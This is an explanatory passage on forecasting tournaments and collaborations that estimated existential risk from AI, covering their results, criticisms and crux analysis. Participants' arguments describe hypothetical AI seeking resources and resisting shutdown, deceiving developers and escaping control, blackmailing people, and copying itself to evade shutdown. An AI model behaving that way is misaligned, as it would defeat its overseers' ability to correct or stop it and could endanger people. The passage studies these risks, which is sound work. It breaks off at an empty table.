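The experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers about risks from natural causes, where they had a record to work from, such as scientists' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. This counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply exaggerate all small probabilities. The two groups disagreed about risks that had no such record.

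The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought it only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. They gave engineered pandemics an even lower chance of causing extinction, about 0.01%. Ord, by contrast, had put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 30 times that from nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some people may be more pessimistic in general, or may hold a considered view that civilization is fragile. Some may also have expected AI to make the other threats worse.

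Clancy (2023) treated the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes, while warning that its forecasts could be wrong. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, his conclusions about whether faster science is worth the danger depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

The experts and superforecasters were much further apart on how AI would affect the world than on how fast the technology would progress. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050, respectively. The experts gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while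 the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy to a similar degree, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' median.

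### How far they moved

In the private first stage, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, so the disagreement appears to have halved.

The convergence looks smaller when the gap is measured as a ratio or in log odds. The experts' estimate began at 12 times the superforecasters' and ended at about eight times, while the gap in log odds fell only from 2.5 to 2.1. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts. If the superforecasters had fallen by as much as the experts in log odds, they would have ended at 0.24%, leaving a gap of 2.8 percentage points. Almost all the convergence in percentage points would therefore have appeared without any convergence in log odds.

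It is also unclear why the experts' forecasts changed. Karger mentioned both persuasion and news during those months, when AI safety was getting more attention. The tournament had no control group of experts who gave forecasts on the same dates without joining the discussion. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if each person's forecast is independent of the others, which is implausible among people who had spent months on the same teams. Dropout may also have distorted the comparison. Karger concluded that persuasion was "largely a wash", and the institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

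The researchers found this puzzling, since rational people with an incentive to persuade one another should have moved closer together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. As support, the researchers report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

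The second finding suggests that believers in AI risk misjudged their opponents. The first is weaker evidence of bias. A person who expects AI progress to accelerate and a person who expects it to level off may make almost the same forecast for the next two years, because their expectations barely differ over so short a period. Karger made this point in the interview. The participants most worried about AI gave much the same shorter-run forecasts as the least worried, as one would expect if they honestly disagreed about later decades. Some of the discussions still sound entrenched. Karger recalled experts citing Ord's book and superforecasters replying that it was only one philosopher's opinion, with neither side making progress. The exchanges that worked were those in which someone pointed out a fact the other person had overlooked.

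Although the two groups disagreed about the size of the risk, both gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Karger thought the groups might also agree on policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, and that researchers may have spent too much effort trying to get the groups' probabilities to match.

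### Criticisms of the tournament

Many participants thought the discussion was poor. In comments under the institute's announcement, one described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. This participant spent around 90 minutes on one early forecast and usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament.

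Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, agreed that some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He replied that critics can always ask for more engagement, and that the tournament got more of it from experts than any earlier study of these risks. His better reply is that participants in the 2023 follow-up spent 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and still barely converged. Poor discussion probably explains part of the result, but not most of it. Karger would still ask fewer questions next time and give the debates more structure.

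About 51% of the experts, whose views matter most here, left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He was less worried about the final estimates, because those who stayed barely changed their minds and he thought those who left would have been no different. His assumption is reasonable but untested, since those who left stopped answering.

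The experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of this movement try to find the most effective ways to do good, and they often worry about AI. The organizers had advertised on the movement's online forum, in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Few of the experts could have been machine-learning specialists, since the 80 places were also for experts on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and existential risk in general. Only about two dozen AI experts answered the survey after the tournament, and an "expert" could be someone at a think tank.

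Karger accepts that this was a convenience sample but notes that its estimates resemble those from earlier surveys of experts. The 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% on one question, so adding more machine-learning researchers might not have lowered the experts' figure. Selection may also have lowered that figure, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to bother with, so the tournament may have missed some of the firmest skeptics too. These biases make the 3% and 0.38% poor guides to what all experts or all good forecasters believe. They matter less for whether people who disagree can persuade one another, although members of a movement may hold its views more firmly than other people would.

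The most troubling criticism is that the estimates may depend on how the question is asked. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Researchers then showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. The median fell to one in 30 million, although nobody had offered an argument. In log odds, that drop is about 18 times as large as the change in the experts' estimates over the whole tournament.

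An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but Karger said in 2024 that the researchers had not yet tried the new wording on either group. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several members of the public chose the lowest one left. Those people probably meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. Since both groups in the tournament answered the same questions, the wording alone can't explain why they disagreed, but it makes small changes in their estimates harder to interpret.

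### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-run questions had known answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant beat neither of two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but did not clearly beat the rule based on current trends.

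The two groups were not equally accurate about AI. Four of the questions concerned how well AI systems would do on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

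| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Participants made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT alerted most people to how quickly language models were improving.

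Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have had the optimism that specialists often have about their own field and been lucky that AI advanced quickly.

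The researchers found no sign that more accurate forecasters were more worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These questions did not distinguish the better judges of extinction risk from the worse ones, perhaps because many concerned slow changes or rare events that didn't happen. The result therefore doesn't support an estimate somewhere in the middle. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

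### Who should have moved

In 2022, experts had good reason to move toward the superforecasters' forecasts, because the superforecasters had a proven record of accuracy. The 2025 scores weaken that reason, because the superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts on the tournament's questions.

There is a stronger case that the superforecasters should have changed their forecasts, at least on AI progress. On the four AI questions, the experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this subject should now favor the experts by about three to one if all four results reflect a single surprise, or by about 65 to one if they are independent. The lower figure is probably closer, since the same wave of progress in language models led to all four results.

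The superforecasters' answers to the later survey give a rough idea of how much this should have changed their estimates of extinction. If they had accepted that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median would have risen from about 0.2% to 1%, still far below the 6% that experts gave on the same assumption. An arrival well before 2070 might have raised it further by leaving more years for something to go wrong. When the survey moved the deadline for extinction to 2200, the superforecasters' figure was 3%. The remaining disagreement is about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and none of the AI results scored so far tests either.

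## The 2023 collaboration between AI skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project partly to test whether the 2022 tournament changed so few minds because of poor engagement. Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that each group could state the other's arguments well by the end, but the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before.

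### Who took part and what they did

The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where each had impressed the organizers or other participants with careful reasoning and a collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers looked for people who could explain the case for concern clearly, starting with names recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searching more widely.

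The groups did not fit the thresholds of 1% and 10% exactly. One skeptic started at 3% and one concerned participant at 4%. Excluding a typing error, the skeptics' first estimates ranged from 3% down to one in a hundred million. In log odds, that range is more than twice the distance between the two groups' medians, so the skeptic who started at 3% was much closer to a typical concerned participant than to some other skeptics.

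The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when a few exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, or roughly three per person.

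The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so live conversation with an opponent took up little of that time. Karger's figure of 50 to 100 hours per person fits the skeptics better than the concerned group. The organizers paid everyone by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and the skeptics generally chose to spend more time on their forecasts.

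The organizers also asked the skeptics to read more, including *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that its staff recommended. Most of the skeptics attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues do not describe a similar program to teach the concerned group the skeptics' case.

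### How far the estimates moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell about 20%, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In log odds, it fell about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, because the two skeptics with the highest estimates lowered them. It is therefore unclear whether the skeptics as a group moved toward the concerned experts.

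In a group of 11, one person can move the median. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because the person in the middle made that change, and it would have stayed at 25% if that person had. The rise in the skeptics' median also depends on one participant, who went from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy reactions to AI as their reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, citing the change in public awareness and a statement on AI risk signed by leading figures in the field. That revision accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. The median participant said that people had taken the risk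 even more seriously than expected. The third came to expect useful regulation in the United States and the European Union after thinking more about how society would respond, and the project may have prompted that thinking.

Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another had found evidence that the arrival of modern humans was less disastrous for other human species than they had assumed. The last, the most worried person in the project, credited the forum and the forecasting exercises with lowering their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%. But this participant had mainly come to think that AI might take control without soon killing everyone, and now put 10% on that outcome, so their fear of losing control to AI apparently had not fallen.

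Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected the typing error. Some of these changes came from engaging with the arguments. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering that conflict might arise in a period when AI systems had growing power over people but were not clearly superior to them. Another raised their estimate partly because they realized that a collapse before 2100 could count even if the last people died much later. They then reversed some of the increase after working out how extreme an economic collapse the definition required.

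One skeptic with a very low estimate doubled it because most other people's were higher, citing "Wisdom of the crowds." This is about the only change in the project that resembles updating in line with Aumann's theorem. But the skeptic had already made larger cuts without giving a reason, and so finished at 0.02%, down from 0.1%.

The largest change in log odds came from the skeptic who started at one in a hundred million. On a call, this participant guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that if they expected to raise the number, it was probably already too low, which is the same point Carlsmith made about predictable changes of mind. The participant multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, this time "with frankly very little in the way of logic", but the result was still only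 one in a million. Without this person and the typing error, the average skeptic moved slightly down in log odds.

### Whether each side could state the other's case

After the project, the organizers asked everyone to name the three best arguments from each side, and the two groups' answers matched fairly well. Skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory with few real examples. Concerned participants listed all of these as the skeptics' arguments. Skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's claims that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to make advanced systems reliably pursue human goals, and that competition would discourage caution. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wrote his summary in the voice of an exasperated opponent, complaining of the skeptics'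 "smug dismissiveness".

The lists also had gaps. Skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, and that there was little reason to expect it to want to harm people. Neither argument appears in the researchers' summary of how the concerned group described the skeptical case, though a few concerned participants did mention that adopting AI could take a long time. The concerned group argued that *survival* would require many things to go right, which is missing from the summary of the skeptics' answers. These omissions matter because timing, motives and what to expect by default were among the main sources of the disagreement.

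This test was also lenient, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have asked skeptics to guess which summaries of the skeptical case came from other skeptics and which came from opponents. The researchers also did not test understanding at the start, so it is unclear how much of it came from the project. Some participants still thought that the other group misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group's understanding of their views. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics' understanding and three were dissatisfied.

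Still, most people's answers reproduced the main points of a case they rejected, which makes it hard to believe that the groups disagreed mainly because they hadn't understood each other's arguments.

### Where the groups agreed

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with the skeptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned participants at 88%. "Powerful" meant outperforming humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

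A participant suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. It defined a set of severe harms in which AI, or people using AI, would cause extinction, cut the population by more than half, or push well-being in the median country below 4 on a ten-point scale. These were the median answers:

| When a severe harm from AI first happens | Concerned participants | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
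| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of severe harm within 1,000 years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about longer periods and a broader set of harms.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. For the period before 2100, participants also estimated the probability of each harm separately. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction at 12%, while the skeptics put it at 0.02%. The skeptics put most of their probability on futures in which people survive but are miserable, for example because a government uses AI to build a surveillance state. Participants did not give the same breakdown for the period after 2100, so the similar totals may reflect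 the concerned group's fear of extinction and the skeptics' fear of dictatorship. The groups also answered this survey only once, so it cannot show whether discussion created any agreement or the groups had agreed all along.

The two groups seemed closer on how much the risk mattered. Several skeptics thought their own risk estimates were alarmingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. When naming the best arguments for concern, skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to say that an unlikely but enormous danger calls for precaution. These comments come from a few people, not a survey of policy views, but they are consistent with the tournament, where both groups made AI their top funding priority.

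The two groups still disagreed when the organizers asked about mass death instead of existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%. This gap was larger in percentage points than the one for existential catastrophe, but smaller in log odds. The institute's 2026 panel of AI experts gave a 5% probability to AI killing a tenth of humanity. Even for this much lower death toll, their estimate was closer to the skeptics' 1% than to the concerned group's 32%.

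### What kept them apart

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about what would come next. The survey asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

The skeptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. A machine that can do 95% of cognitive work may still fail at the remaining tasks, and those may be the important ones, as developers of self-driving cars found. Robots may lag far behind software. Companies and governments may also find a powerful system too expensive to deploy, or choose not to use it. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be built by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

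The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that a system could act through computers and through people it paid or blackmailed, without needing robots. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that the world already has millions of very clever people, yet AI companies employ only a few hundred of them because more would cost too much. AI researchers that cost about as much as human ones might therefore change little. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that finding and training talented people takes years, while copies of a trained model would be available at once and far more cheaply. Dean, another skeptic, said that there were not enough chips to run millions of copies all the time, and that new factories take years to build. The three were answering each other's arguments, which had not been every participant's experience of the tournament.

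The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. People might then be obstacles. Most skeptics thought this was possible but wanted to see it in practice before giving it much weight. They also noted that violence endangers whoever uses it and consumes their resources. Kim added that the AI systems most capable of exterminating humanity would have the least need to do so, while those weak enough to see people as a threat would probably fail.

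One answer was that an advanced enough system might be able to wipe people out using few of its resources, or do so as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked the skeptics whether it would matter if extinction took less than 0.1% of an AI's resources, and Flint said it would. Claire gave the example of ants, which people mostly leave alone but perhaps wouldn't if getting rid of them all took so little. Pascal then suggested that 30 years of 15% annual economic growth driven by AI probably wouldn't make extinction take so small a share of an AI's resources, but that a longer period of 30% growth could. This was one of the more productive exchanges, because it turned a dispute about motives into one about resources and growth rates, where both sides could say what would change their minds.

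#### What each side expected by default

Rosenberg and colleagues think these disputes stemmed from broader differences in worldview. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that forecasts of upheaval usually fail. Concerned participants started from cases in which species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

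The concerned group expected AI to make the world either much better or much worse, while the skeptics doubted it would change the world that much in either direction by 2100. The concerned participants gave a 38% chance to a future in which AI is widely used and well-being in the median country exceeds 8 out of 10 by that date. The skeptics gave this outcome a 13.5% chance and thought a middling score was about twice as likely.

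According to a concerned participant called Teshi, skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If a skeptic thinks extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a concerned participant thinks survival requires four things, each with a 93% chance, the chance of all four is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe. These results match the two groups' starting medians, even though each probability looks moderate on its own.

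Both methods are sound in principle, and a complete model of the future would give the same answer with either. Both can mislead people who leave out routes to the outcome or forget that the steps are connected. For example, an AI that has already deceived its developers is more likely than an average one to escape their control. The useful question is therefore whether each list is complete and its probabilities account for these connections, which is narrower than whether the world is generally fragile.

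A recorded call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how hard it was to get that far. Wesley compared humanity to someone driving a car with a jammed accelerator. He couldn't say exactly how the driver would crash, but he expected a crash unless someone fixed the engine. Blake agreed that the car might well crash, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. He also found it suspicious that the danger was supposed to come within the lifetimes of people now alive.

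Wesley tried to find out which step Blake rejected. Blake did not rule out AI that could in theory kill everyone. He thought existing safeguards looked inadequate and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how anyone could believe all this and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of his probability to the countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those should turn out well.

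Wesley's question exposes a weakness in Blake's position. Uncertainty about what will happen is a good reason to distrust any particular story of disaster, but it is not by itself a reason to expect safety. Blake needed another argument, such as humanity's long record of surviving surprises. Wesley's position has a matching weakness, because he needed to show why AI is different enough to set that record aside. At the end of the hour, the moderator and Wesley both said they were still confused. Wesley thought forecasts could not settle most of the disagreement.

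### Whether argument failed

The skeptics provide the clearest evidence that argument has little effect. They read the case for AI risk at length, questioned people who work on it and spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain much of their skepticism, although some critics of the tournament suspected that superforecasters had dismissed AI risk because they had never properly heard the case for it.

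Argument might still persuade people outside this study. The organizers chose skeptics with very low estimates who had already spent months in a tournament that paid people to persuade them, with little success. The concerned participants were probably hard to persuade too, since many of them worked on AI safety. The study included nobody who was undecided.

The result also does not show that the participants were stubborn. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants got little new evidence about AI from talking and reading comments. Someone who had already considered an argument before her first forecast has no reason to change that forecast when she hears the argument again. This explanation fits the concerned group, who dealt with these questions professionally, better than it fits skeptics who were reading some of the material for the first time.

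The project was a weaker test of whether a thorough presentation of the skeptical case would reassure the concerned participants, because they put in fewer than half as many hours as the skeptics and had no equivalent course of reading. Yet their estimates fell by more percentage points than the skeptics' estimates changed.

The project had no control group, so it cannot show how much of that fall the discussion caused. If GPT-4 made similar researchers outside the project more worried, the discussion may have lowered participants' estimates by more than five points. Participants mostly attributed the fall to news, but people sometimes misjudge why they changed their minds. The lack of a control group also makes the skeptics' small change hard to interpret, because discussion and news could have pushed their estimates in opposite directions.

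Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, may have narrowed the range of arguments in it. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and much of the skeptics' reading, and people whom one foundation knows and trusts are likely to have read the same things and to favor the same style of reasoning. Skeptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments might have responded better to worried researchers who based their case on experiments with existing systems. The definition of an AI-caused catastrophe also relied on the judgment of a panel of the foundation's researchers. Open Philanthropy's role probably didn't bias the result toward finding no persuasion, since a foundation with its own AI risk experts would presumably have liked to see skeptics convinced.

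In discussing their results, the researchers call the project "moderate evidence" that poor engagement and misunderstanding do not explain the disagreement, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" is the better description because the project had 22 participants and no control group.

For future projects, the organizers suggest choosing fewer people who work especially well together, giving them research assistants, and having them spend more time together, some of it in person. Longer conversations would have helped Blake and Wesley, who ran out of time just as they reached their central disagreement. The organizers would also need a randomly chosen control group to find out what the conversations themselves change.

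## Whether events would change estimates that argument did not

Few participants in the 2023 collaboration changed their minds after hearing the other side, but participants could say which events would change their estimates. They spent much of the eight weeks on crux questions, almost all of which will be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if that event happened. At least one of the events has now happened, and people could reasonably disagree about whether several others have.

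### How to measure a crux

The project collected forecasts on 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. The researchers asked people only what they would believe if an event happened. To calculate what people should believe if it didn't, they used the rule that a coherent person's possible later estimates average out to her current one.

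In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. For her estimates to average 20%, she must drop to 15.7% if it doesn't:

(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

The value of information measures how much Alice expects to learn about the catastrophe, U, from finding out whether the crux, C, happened:

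Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. D is how much Alice would expect her score to improve if she used her new estimate instead of her old one. The researchers preferred D to the change in percentage points because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

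With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0080 if Alice's crux happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, the best possible question, whose answer would settle whether it will happen, would have a value of 0.217. Alice's crux therefore has about 2% of the maximum value, which is close to the best that the concerned group found among questions with answers by 2030.

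A question is uninformative for someone whose estimate doesn't depend on the answer. In *adversarial-collab*, the data the Forecasting Research Institute released with the project, a skeptic called Eve gave a 15% chance to a wave of costly and harmful cyberattacks. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

The value of discrimination measures how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement:

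Value of discrimination = gap now − [c × gap if C happens + (1 − c) × gap if it doesn't]

The gap between estimates *a* and *b* is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The researchers calculate *c*, a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, by multiplying the two people's odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability. A positive value means the pair should expect to converge, and a negative value means they should expect to move further apart.

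Suppose one person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether or not it does. Another gives AGI a 1% chance of coming, and puts the risk at 60% if it comes and 0.4% if it doesn't. The gap between them is 1.28 now, and would fall to zero if AGI comes or rise to 1.53 if it doesn't. Using a compromise probability of 50% that AGI comes, the expected gap is about 0.77, or 40% less disagreement than now. No question in the project came anywhere near that reduction for a typical pair.

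### The strongest shared crux

The best question for bringing the camps together was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median forecast was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among skeptics. These numbers are rough, since the concerned group's median had been 40% in a ten-minute forecast on a slightly different wording.

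There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of these pairs, one of the two versions of this question was the most useful of all those with answers by 2030. No other question came first for more than seven. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical result with Blake, the skeptic from the recorded call, and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points |
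|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise of 22%. Weighted accordingly, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure the reduction is 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give an expected gap of 21.5 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

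Even this small convergence depends on using the compromise probability that the evaluators will find something. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her possible estimates average out to her current one and Blake's hardly changes. Yael therefore has no reason to expect convergence. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, because he thinks the evaluators will probably find nothing and Yael will then lower her estimate.

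A positive finding would have a bigger effect on the typical skeptic than on Blake. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The gap between those medians would shrink by less than one percentage point, but in log odds it would fall from 5.8 to 3.5, far more than it fell during the eight weeks of discussion. The question scores poorly because skeptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. When the researchers recalculated the question's value to skeptics using the concerned group's higher probabilities for that finding, the median value was about 120 times higher.

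The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others said it would reassure them that evaluators were good enough to catch these abilities in time. A skeptic called James said such a finding would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

### Waiting for one's own side

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most valuable for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would say that their estimates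 had halved. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if this happened and rise to about 32% if it didn't.

Nine skeptics answered a question about whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates, and seven of them would not have changed their own estimates either way. One, called Gus, wrote of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me." For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to increase disagreement by about 10%, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates and only the concerned participant would react.

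Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants weren't simply deferring to their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something important. It is sensible to learn from them, as people in Aumann's theorem learn from each other's estimates. But participants here seem to learn mostly from their own camp. Even that learning can stall if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster's estimate to change before changing their own.

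The camps also differed in what evidence about AI itself would change their estimates. A theoretical solution to AI alignment, accepted by most people who had thought about it carefully, would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% but left the median skeptic's at 0.1%. Skeptics would have responded more to demonstrations of harm, such as an AI deliberately swinging an election without being told to, or to signs that a technology capable of killing everyone would soon exist. Research that resolves one side's doubts may therefore not change the other side's estimates.

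Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, meaning that by the participants' own account the answers would not change their estimates of existential risk. These included the often-debated questions of whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require testing before AI systems are deployed, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. A few of the six may have had no value because they were poorly worded. For example, both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power, but several participants thought that peer-reviewed examples of this would be too easy to produce.

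With only 11 people in each camp, much of the ranking is noise. The researchers redrew their samples at random many times to see which results held up. The question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the redrawn skeptic samples, but most of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions could have come in almost any order. The researchers also didn't ask what people would believe if several of the events happened together, which may matter more than any single answer.

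### Which events have happened

These are the 2023 forecasts for some of the questions, with their status in early December 2026:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
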